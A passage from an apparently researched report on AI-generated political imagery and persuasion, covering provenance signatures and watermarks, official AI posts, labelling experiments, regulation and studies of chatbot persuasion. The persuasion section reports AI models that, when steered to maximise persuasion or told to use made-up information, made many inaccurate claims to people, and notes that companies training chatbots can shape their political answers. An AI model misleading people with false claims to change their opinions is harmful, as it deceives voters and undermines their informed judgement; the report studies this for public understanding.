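To check a file, a viewer's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one. It then tests the signature and looks for the certificate on a list of trusted signers. The hashes won't match if someone has changed the picture without updating the record, and the signature check will fail if someone has rewritten the record.

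Removing a provenance record is much easier than forging one. The record is stored in the file beside the image data, so a screenshot doesn't copy it. Platforms can also strip it when they re-encode an upload (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*). In either case, the resulting file shows no sign that a record ever existed.

An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself. Google's SynthID slightly changes the pixels of an AI image in a pattern that people can't see but a detector can find. A screenshot copies the pixels, so the pattern can survive when a C2PA record would not. However, the watermark usually shows only that a particular company's system made or edited the image, and it doesn't include a history of the edits. Attackers can also remove watermarks. Wu and colleagues cite one method, MarkNull, that researchers presented in August 2026.

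Neither system covers every generator. People can download some image models and run them on their own computers, beyond the control of any company that adds watermarks. An image without a watermark could therefore be a real photograph, a fake from a generator that doesn't add one, or a fake that has lost its watermark.

### A restored column and a golden eagle

In October 2026, Trump posted before-and-after photographs of a White House column to show off restoration work. According to gen-ai.news' *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work* (2026), Google's detection tool flagged the "after" picture as "made or edited with OpenAI". The tool could recognise a competitor's image because OpenAI adds C2PA records and SynthID watermarks to its pictures. Reddit users had also noticed that the column had a different number of steps on each side, and that neither matched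 the "before" picture.

The flag is good evidence that an OpenAI tool processed the picture, but it doesn't show how much the tool changed. Someone may have used it to generate an image of the old column restored, or to tidy up a real photograph of the finished work. The mismatched steps and nearly identical camera angles make the first explanation more likely. In either case, the flag can't show whether workers restored the column, which a visitor with a phone could establish more easily than any detector.

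Marks had exposed an official picture as AI-generated before. On 29 June, the White House posted an image of a golden eagle attached to the Truman Balcony and called it a gift for the building's anniversary. *Metadata reveals Trump post about 'golden gift'* (Henderson, 2026) reported that the file's metadata showed AI had made the image. Marks can also protect officials. *Fact Check* (Duke, 2025) used SynthID to show that a photograph of Trump leaning on a walker was fake.

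These cases all involve AI images that kept their marks. Protecting a genuine recording requires a signature from the camera, but a camera will also sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a screen showing a fake. A genuine picture can also carry a false caption. Nor does an accurate AI label make a claim true. Wu and colleagues describe a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, China, whose publisher was detained even though the post carried an AI label.

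### Do labels make unlabelled images more believable?

If some images carry AI labels, viewers may assume that unlabeled ones are real, which is called the implied authenticity effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested it in April 2025 by showing 877 German Instagram users twelve posts each, mostly about politics. Six posts contained AI-made or AI-altered images, and six contained real news photographs. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, carried a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether each pictured event had happened, and the table shows the change in their ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

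| Images | Change in rating | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| AI images labelled "AI-generated" | −9.1 | Unlikely |
| AI images labelled "Misleading" | −9.3 | Unlikely |
| All unlabelled images | +1.9 | Unlikely |
| Unlabelled real photographs | +2.4 | Unlikely |
| Unlabelled AI images | +1.1 | Yes |

Labelling AI images lowered belief in them by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.057, about a fifth as much. Belief in real photographs clearly rose. Belief in unlabelled AI images may have risen slightly, but the study was too small to tell, and the difference between the two increases could be due to chance. It is therefore unclear whether the labels helped people tell real from AI-generated images when neither was labelled, or just made them less suspicious of all unlabelled images.

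Labeling particular images seems not to reduce trust in real ones, and may even increase it slightly, whereas the general warnings that Ternovski and colleagues tested made people doubt real and fake videos alike.

Some of the extra belief was also justified. In the group without labels, half the images were real. In the labelled groups, six of the nine unlabelled images (67%) were real. Someone who knew this and trusted the labels could reasonably have raised their ratings of unlabelled images by up to 17 points, but people raised them by only two.

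Labels justify less confidence in unlabelled images on real platforms, because the platforms miss many fakes. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which the platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified. Suppose 59 of every 1,000 images are fake, as in the earlier Canadian example, and platforms correctly label 33% of them. About 39 fakes remain among roughly 980 unlabelled images, so the fake share falls from 5.9% to 4%. Viewers have reason to be only about two percentage points more confident that an unlabelled image is real, and they would extend that confidence to the 39 missed fakes too.

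The experiment may not predict how people respond to official accounts. The researchers blurred the account names, and a missing label might reassure viewers more if they believed a government had a duty to add one. The participants also had an average age of 31, most were highly educated, and only 27 placed themselves on the political right.

LeeYouk also describes an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which AI labels made participants more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. People seem to treat a label about how an image was made as evidence of whether the accompanying claim is true.

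One response is to label real items as well as fake ones. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024) showed 204 people, mostly young Americans, dozens of short clips of Joe Biden, each correctly marked "actual video" or "Deepfake". Participants later remembered the correct status of 93.8% of the fakes but only 84.2% of the real clips. They misremembered about one real clip in six as fake, even though it had been labeled as real. The study had no group without labels, so it doesn't show how much the labels helped.

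### Would more detail help?

An AI label usually doesn't tell viewers whether someone brightened a photograph or invented the whole scene. In November 2026, LeeYouk described a prototype social media feed that lets people who post images explain what they used AI for, attach the original and mark the altered areas. Viewers can see this information and how often the account has disclosed using AI. An automatic detector checks each post for undeclared AI use.

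Fifteen American creators each used the system to post three AI-made or AI-edited images about the war between the United States and Iran. Another 15 people viewed nine posts about the war, including three with unaltered photographs. Twelve of these viewers said they understood how AI had been used, and 14 said the information helped them decide how much to trust an image.

Viewers could understand a disclosure without trusting the picture. They rated the credibility of one fully generated image at 1.53 out of 5, one partly generated image at 2.33 and one real photograph at 4.27. All 15 viewers found the real photograph more credible than the fully generated image. These results are encouraging for authentic evidence, but the pictures also differed in content, and the study had no comparison group using an ordinary feed.

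The creators described their images less reliably than the viewers' enthusiasm suggests. Given the same fully generated picture of an airstrike, nine described the technique as scene simulation, two as visual enhancement and one as audio cleanup. For another picture, nine creators attached a source image although the researchers had not given them one. These creators had no reason to deceive anyone, and an official who wanted to mislead people could provide much less accurate information.

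The detector would not reliably catch such an official. In a test on 400 images, it detected 73% of fully generated images but only 35% of partly edited ones. The feed displays "No AI involvement detected" when the person posting has not declared any AI use and the detector finds none. About two-thirds of undeclared edits like those in the test would receive that notice. Yet 12 of the 15 viewers thought the system could identify AI content accurately, perhaps because the researchers had shown them only AI images that the detector caught.

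### Who pays when most real recordings are signed?

Signing genuine recordings avoids some of these problems, because a valid signature gives viewers a reason to believe a recording. It also changes what they should infer about recordings that lack a valid signature. The table again uses 1,000 recordings, 59 of them fake, on the assumption that no fake has a valid camera signature.

| Share of genuine recordings signed | Genuine recordings left unsigned | Share of unsigned recordings that are fake |
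|---|---|---|
| None | 941 | 6% |
| 50% | 471 | 11% |
| 90% | 94 | 39% |
| 99% | 9 | 86% |

The number of fakes is the same in every row, so an unsigned recording looks more suspect only because other people have started signing theirs. Widespread signing would help most people who film something real, but the few who don't sign would find it much harder to be believed.

These few would tend to be bystanders with old or cheap phones, people whose messaging app had stripped the provenance record, and sources who leak a recording without the original file. People filming abuses may remove the record on purpose, because the time, place or device listed in it could help the authorities find them. C2PA does not require a signer to publish the photographer's name, but someone filming the police may not want to rely on the settings being right.

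A politician caught on an unsigned recording could also cast doubt on it by asking why it has no signature, which sounds more reasonable than simply calling it fake. This tactic would work best on viewers who were already unsure, as the earlier arithmetic on denials showed.

Viewers can avoid some of this unfairness by asking whether the person recording could have signed the file. Suppose a protest produces 100 recordings, six of them fake, and nobody there has a phone that can sign. Real and fake recordings alike are unsigned, so a missing signature is no reason to doubt any of them, and the chance that any one is fake is still 6%. The 39% in the table applies only when a viewer knows nothing about a recording except that it is unsigned. Similarly, under Dashti's proposed court rule, a missing record alone would not justify a challenge. But platforms and insurers that process thousands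 of files automatically may find it cheaper to apply the average to every unsigned file.

### The rules in force

Governments have mostly regulated AI-made content and left genuine recordings alone. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| | Start date | Satire | Government accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2 August 2026, with a delay to 2 December for marks from older generators | A lighter duty to disclose | Covered |
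| China | 1 September 2025 | No separate exception | No separate exception |
| India | 20 February 2026 | No separate exception, but the rules cover only realistic content | Treated like other users |
| United States | No federal labelling law; California's rules for AI companies began on 2 August 2026 | Strong free-speech protection | No general duty to label |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to put machine-readable marks on what their systems produce. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 later gave systems already on the market four more months to comply, a period that ended on 2 December, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Since 2 August, Article 50 has also required organisations that publish deepfakes to label them visibly. They cannot rely on the machine-readable mark, because people must be able to see or hear the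 disclosure without special tools (European Commission, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The EU's definition of a deepfake is broader than the one used so far in this report, because it covers realistic places, objects and events as well as people. The European Commission's July guidelines (2026) exclude scenes that defy the laws of physics and could not mislead anyone, such as a person flying unaided. Such scenes would need no label, but a video like the one of Kharg Island probably would. The guidelines also require a hidden mark on edits that change a person's skin colour, so an AI edit like the one to the Levy Armstrong photograph would need one.

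Satirists must still disclose a deepfake, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. This lighter duty applies only if the work is "evidently" satirical, and an analysis on the legal site Mondaq concludes that any ambiguity rules it out under the draft guidelines. The law firm Covington adds that, under the draft, it doesn't matter whether the publisher meant to deceive anyone. A government that posted a realistic altered photograph therefore could not easily avoid the full disclosure duty by calling it a meme after people complained.

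Public authorities count as users of AI under the Act, so a ministry has to label its deepfakes as a company does. Personal, non-professional use is exempt, so the duty may not cover a politician's own account. The duty applies to those who use the AI system, so an official who only shares someone else's fake may not have to label it. European regulators are unlikely to fine the White House, but they can still affect its posts indirectly. If the company behind a generator marks its images everywhere to comply with EU law, images the White House makes with that generator will be marked too.

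Those marks can easily disappear once an image is online, because the guidelines only encourage platforms to preserve them. In the audit that LeeYouk cites, the four platforms labelled 61% of test uploads that carried standard marks, and they often stripped the marks. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that a company can comply fully even if a person who receives the image from a friend learns nothing.

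A code of practice gives more detail on how to comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June. The code is voluntary, but the Commission promises in *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026) that enforcement for companies that sign will focus on whether they follow it. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the law.

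China requires AI-generated content to carry both visible labels and hidden marks in the file's data. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that it also penalises people who remove labels and people who mislabel human-made content as AI-generated. The second penalty is unusual in that it could apply to someone who puts a false AI label on a genuine recording. But a government could use it selectively, punishing critics who question official footage while ignoring officials who dismiss evidence of abuse.

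India's amended Information Technology Rules require services that make realistic synthetic media to label it and, where feasible, embed lasting provenance data. Large platforms must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and check the answers. Because the rules cover only content that looks real, India's openly cartoonish soft fakes should mostly fall outside them. A realistic satirical video would need a label, even if most viewers recognized it as satire.

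The United States has no equivalent federal law. President Biden's 2023 executive order promoted watermarking, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Wu and colleagues note that federal regulators began enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act in May 2026, but that law concerns the removal of non-consensual intimate images and does not require labels on political fakes.

California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI companies to embed hidden marks and offer users visible labels. Lawmakers delayed its start from January to August 2026. From January 2027, large platforms will have to show users the provenance data they find and may not knowingly strip it. Makers of new cameras and phones will have to support provenance marking from 2028. In December 2025, as Duke notes, Trump signed an executive order intended to limit state regulation of AI, but an order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

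American courts are wary of forcing satirists to label their work. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law on deceptive election content that allowed parodies only if they were labeled. The maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris had challenged the law. Congress could probably require federal agencies to label synthetic media, because free-speech rights protect people from the government and do not exempt an agency from rules that Congress makes for it. The president's personal account would be a harder case. A state such as California would have little power over federal agencies or the president's account.

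### Should official accounts have to sign and label?

Governments could start by digitally signing the genuine photographs and videos they publish. They run relatively few accounts and have staff who can manage the keys. If a defence ministry signed its footage of a strike, others would find it harder to pass off a fake as official or to dismiss the real footage as fake. If an agency later posted an altered version of a signed photograph, journalists could compare it with a saved copy of the original, even if the agency had deleted its own.

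The main objection to provenance records is that they would help governments more than the people who film them. After a disputed shooting, the police might release signed body-camera footage while a witness has only an unsigned phone video. The signature would show that the police footage came from a particular camera, but not what happened before the recording began. Viewers could easily trust the police too much because they have better equipment.

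Phones that sign by default would narrow that gap. If people had to turn signing on, few would, and those at greatest risk might not know how. But default signing would also raise adoption towards the levels in the lower rows of the table, where people who can't or won't sign look most suspicious. Leaving out names and locations unless the user adds them would reduce the risk to witnesses. Platforms could label signed files without adding a warning to unsigned ones, although viewers may still distrust files without a label.

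The case for requiring official accounts to label realistic synthetic media is stronger. If the Kharg video had carried a visible AI label, reporters and readers would have known at once that it was not footage of an attack. The label would not have ruled out a real attack that night, but it would have removed one source of confusion.

Officials have little reason to add such labels voluntarily. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less. An official who discloses may therefore be trusted less than one who stays quiet, and a disclosure rule that applied to both would remove the advantage of staying quiet.

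Hameleers found that a hostile fake damaged its target's reputation even when viewers doubted it, and labels would do little to prevent that. Officials could also comply by labelling hundreds of obvious cartoons, which would make the practice look responsible without giving viewers new information. A narrower rule could exempt plainly impossible scenes and require a label on any realistic picture of a person or event. It could also require a link to the original for any altered photograph.

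An official might put an AI label on a genuine recording that embarrassed the government. A labelling rule would also need to forbid this, and someone outside the government would have to enforce it. Without independent enforcement, the rule could make official fakes more persuasive, because viewers who expected a label on every fake would have more reason to believe an unlabelled one.

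## Does a public used to synthetic media become easier to persuade at scale?

In June 2026 a conservative group, Citizens for Sanity, was running AI-made ads against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas. One showed him at a border fence, rolling out a mat that read "Everybody is welcome" while men with tattoos and guns cheered. Talarico had once said the border should have a giant welcome mat and a lock on the door. Tuquero (2026) reports that his critics often leave out the lock. Many viewers could probably see that the scene was invented, and an AI label would have confirmed it, but they could still have come away thinking that Talarico wanted an open border.

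### Persuasion without a false event

Deceiving people about an event means making them believe that something happened when it didn't. Campaigns can also change minds without a convincing fake, through arguments, volume (repeating a view from many accounts until it seems popular) or tailoring (choosing the message that suits each audience).

Doubting images gives little protection against AI-written arguments. A photograph is evidence of an event because a camera was there, so an AI-generated image doesn't have the same value. But an argument for importing cheaper medicines is equally good or bad whoever wrote it. The reliability of its factual claims does depend on the writer's honesty and care, so a reader who knows that AI makes mistakes has some reason to discount those claims.

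A large volume of posts can also deceive people about how many others hold a view. Someone who has learned to distrust pictures from official accounts has no particular reason to distrust fifty differently worded text posts.

### Do labels weaken AI-written arguments?

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers discount an argument when they know AI wrote it. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message supporting a policy on geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes or the liability of social media platforms. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. Some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and some were not told who the author was.

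Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The increase differed by only 0.11 points between people who saw the AI label and people who saw no label, and the data make it unlikely that the label reduced the effect by more than about 1.7 points. Of those who saw the label, 94.6% believed that AI was the author, so people had taken it in. They found the message about as accurate as the other groups did and were about as willing to share it.

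Messages with the human label did about one point better than those with the AI label, a difference that could be due to chance. Only older people clearly responded less to messages with the AI label, by about three points.

The study had no control group that read nothing, so some of the 9.74 points may come from people answering the same question twice. That doesn't affect the comparison between labels, but the choice of policies might, because the researchers deliberately picked ones on which few people have firm views. The label also described the model as an expert, which a legal notice would not do.

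Other studies disagree about labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label named AI as the author. The results may differ because people can rate an argument poorly and still change their minds after reading it. Gallegos and colleagues measured the change in opinion directly, which is what matters to a campaign.

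### What a conversation adds

Chatbots can also answer a voter's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models, for about nine minutes on average. Conversations moved opinions more than a 200-word message from the same model did, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The published differences imply that the messages moved people by about seven points and the conversations by about ten.

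A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of their effect remained. By contrast, most of the damage from the fake speeches in Hameleers's experiment was gone within a week, although that experiment measured opinions of politicians and the GPT-4o study measured opinions of policies.

The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the conversation to a person's views and background added only 0.43 points on average, and never more than one point.

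Automated checks, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of claims across all the conversations as accurate. But when the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to rely on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

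The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling one model to use made-up information produced more inaccurate claims but no significant gain in persuasion. Study co-author David Rand told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A model that makes as many claims as possible may get more of them wrong. The effect on voters is similar, though, since few people check a dozen statistics during a chat.

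Conversations with AI also change opinions of candidates, which are usually firmer than opinions of obscure policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments around the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Dialogues of three to five rounds shifted preferences more than political advertising usually does, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so those who changed their minds did so knowing they were talking to an AI.

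### Can people persuade as well as AI?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI models against increasingly skilled people. The most skilled were 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The table shows how far each group moved opinions of British policies compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

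| Persuader | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement could be due to chance. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

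The AI's lead seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

In *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (Axios, 2026), a Republican operative describes a plan to have AI agents phone voters and argue for the party's candidates. An AI caller can't speak 294 words a second, so it might lose much of the advantage AI has in text. It would still have a large cost advantage, because a campaign could run thousands of calls at once. The experiments tested only text, so neither point is certain.

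### Variation, translation and tailoring

Campaigns in Taiwan and India were using AI to produce messages in large numbers before these experiments appeared. Daepp and colleagues describe "AIPasta", in which operators use AI to reword one message many times instead of copying and pasting it. An Indian influencer explained that identical captions attract fact-checkers, who point out that somebody has paid for them. Indian operators used ChatGPT to vary the wording but still hired people to post the messages, because labour was cheap.

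The rewording also seems to make a view look more popular. Daepp and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more likely to see real agreement in AIPasta than in copied posts. In Taiwan, a burst of AIPasta followed a government alert that mistranslated a satellite flyover as a missile launch. Audrey Tang, the digital minister, compared the general tactic to a denial-of-service attack, in which a flood of traffic crowds out ordinary users.

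AI translation has also made foreign influence campaigns harder to recognise in Taiwan. Mistakes in converting mainland China's simplified characters to Taiwan's traditional ones had long helped people spot them, and AI makes fewer of these mistakes. Ethan Tu, the founder of Taiwan AI Labs, instead became suspicious of accounts that argued fluently in Chinese on a local forum and in English about American politics at the same time. The Indian consultant Ritwick Shrivastav used AI translation mainly for office work. His local staff used ChatGPT to send him reports in rough English, which let him work in parts of India whose languages he did not speak.

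Indian creators also tailored videos to the audience's caste and occupation. The British experiments suggest that tailoring an argument adds little to its persuasiveness, but this may not apply to the Indian videos, because the researchers assigned the issues that participants discussed. A campaign can raise one issue with farmers and another with shopkeepers, and that choice may matter more than the wording.

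A viewer who assumed that every picture online was fake would still be exposed to all of this. It also doesn't depend on a president or other officials posting jokes, because the accounts that benefit most from AIPasta are anonymous and have no reputation to protect.

### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that US spending on these ads was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and that Republican-affiliated groups ran 90% of them.

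The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had counted 33 AI-made ads and about $20 million in spending on them by May. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported 164 ads and just under $80 million in early September. By 11 October, the project had found 220 videos and more than $137 million in spending, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

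More than 70% of those 220 videos carried no notice that AI was used to make them. The true share is probably higher, because the project finds AI ads partly by searching for disclaimers and is more likely to miss ads without them. In the September count, undisclosed ads made up 69% of the total but 78% of the spending, so the bigger campaigns disclosed less.

The figures are weaker evidence about deception than they seem. They include the full cost of running each ad, even if AI supplied only a stock shot of a handshake. The 2024 total used for comparison is under $50,000, so adding a single overlooked $450,000 ad from that year would cut the ratio by a factor of ten. Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* also suggests that the $20 million in AI ads found by May was only about 1% of total ad spending.

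Some of the most prominent ads were realistic and hostile. Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, ran one in which an AI-made Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and talked about God and gender. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* reports that the speech combined real remarks, some reworded and some out of context. A viewer who learns that the video is AI-made still won't know which of the words were Talarico's.

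### Did official posts make this easier?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people who have seen many official AI posts are easier to persuade than people who have seen few. In the closest study, Gallegos and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI tools reacted to the labels much as others did. This is weak evidence, because using a chatbot is different from following a president who posts AI videos.

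Official posts could still help persuaders indirectly, by making it less politically risky for other politicians to use AI. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy & Technology says in Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) that campaigns held back in 2024 because staff and consultants thought voters would punish deepfakes. He thought that belief was "crumbling" and pointed to videos from Trump and the White House. His colleague Isabel Linzer told Tuquero that the administration's AI imagery was "a really normalizing force". The campaigns' fear may always have been exaggerated, since deceptive AI use did not make parties less popular in Jungherr and colleagues' experiment.

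In November 2025 Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, released a deepfake in which Senator Jon Ossoff seemed to say that he had seen a farm only on Instagram. Collins defended it by saying, "Our team is doing it just like the White House." He used the White House's posts as a justification, but he might have released the video without their example.

Other causes would produce the same pattern. Republican strategists told Axios that AI ads are cheaper and easier to make than ordinary ones. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, attributes the gap between the parties to Republicans' more favourable view of AI. Democrats saw the same White House posts, yet pro-Democratic sponsors ran only 11% of the AI ads in the September count. This may be because politicians mainly copy their own leaders, or because the parties view AI differently.

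A second possible link is that official posts weaken the demand for disclosure, but there is no direct evidence for this. The Texas Tribune (2026) found no disclosure on an AI video Senator John Cornyn posted in January that showed a primary rival as a "show dog". Because campaigns make these choices themselves under uneven state laws, missing disclaimers are not evidence that voters care less about disclosure.

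The limited evidence suggests that demand for disclosure rules continues. By June 2026 more than 30 states had laws on AI-generated media in political ads, usually requiring a disclaimer, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reports that Democrats wanted to make disclosure compulsory if they won back Congress. Demand might have grown faster without the official posts, but nobody has measured that. Even if demand did weaken, the main effect would be on people's ability to identify fakes, because labels did little to reduce persuasion in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment.

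The remaining possibility, which Renée DiResta expects, is that people rely on their own side to tell them what is real. Ridout thinks voters are tempted to say, "I'm not going to believe anything." Few people can keep disbelieving everything, and those who stop checking what is real still need a source for their opinions.

In 2020, Americans' party loyalties already influenced which videos they believed were real. In an experiment described in WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger asked Americans to pick out deepfakes from a feed of news clips. In one genuine clip, Barack Obama hinted that he might reach a deal with Russia's president once an election was over. Half of Republicans accepted the clip as real, but only 20% of Democrats did. For a genuine clip of Donald Trump urging caution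 about COVID-19, the figures were 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats.

This is direct evidence of partisan judgement, but it predates the official posts by years, so it can't show their effect. Partisans can also still be persuaded. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, chatbots moved both Harris and Trump supporters towards the opposing candidate. In the 2026 debating experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people. If voters do retreat to partisans they trust, getting them to talk to a chatbot may be harder than persuading them once they do.

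### Were the fears exaggerated?

*Don't Panic Yet*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that alarm about generative AI and elections has been overblown. Changing many people's minds is difficult, campaigns struggle to reach the people they want, and AI-driven microtargeting adds little. People's circumstances and loyalties influence their votes much more than AI content does. Brookings likewise says the alarm before the 2024 election rested on very little evidence.

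Experiments on deepfakes support part of this. Barari and colleagues showed people an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic presidential candidate. It deceived 42% of those who watched a deepfake video, 44% of those who heard audio and 42% of those who read text. The video lowered opinions of her no more than an ordinary attack ad did.

Jackson and Harper (2025) agree in *Promise and Peril* that many predicted threats did not appear in 2024. But if campaigns avoided synthetic media because they feared a backlash, as Harper says, 2024 offers little evidence of what will happen when they use it more freely.

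Evidence from 2026 shows that campaigns now use AI widely, so people can no longer take reassurance from its absence. It also shows that AI can be more persuasive than skilled people in text, which weakens the claim that AI only produces the same persuasion at lower cost. Sceptics still seem to be right about microtargeting, at least when it comes to arguments.

The best reason to doubt that AI can persuade people at scale is still the difficulty of reaching enough of them. Participants in these experiments were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues question whether people would keep up long political discussions with AI outside a survey. If a campaign persuaded 1% of voters to have such a conversation and each moved by ten points, average opinion would move by 0.1 points, of which about 0.04 would remain a month later. For a one-point shift to remain after a month, the campaign would have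 to reach a quarter of the electorate, assuming its opponents did not respond. Even then, the shift would be in opinions on an issue and not necessarily in votes.

Ads reach many more people, but nobody has shown how many votes the $187 million changed. Some of that spending probably replaced conventional ads that would have worked as well, and it may even have hurt the sponsors. FiftyPlusOne cites growing evidence that AI ads can backfire, and some operatives told Axios that voters might see the people behind a deepfake as dishonest. Bruce Schneier's essay *AI and the Future of American Politics* warns that the most important uses of AI in the midterms may not become known until 2027 or later.

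The reach problem could shrink without any effort by campaigns, because hundreds of millions of people already start conversations with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A campaign can't write the chatbot's answers, but the company that trains the model can influence them. In the 2025 experiments, training changed a model's persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in computing power would.
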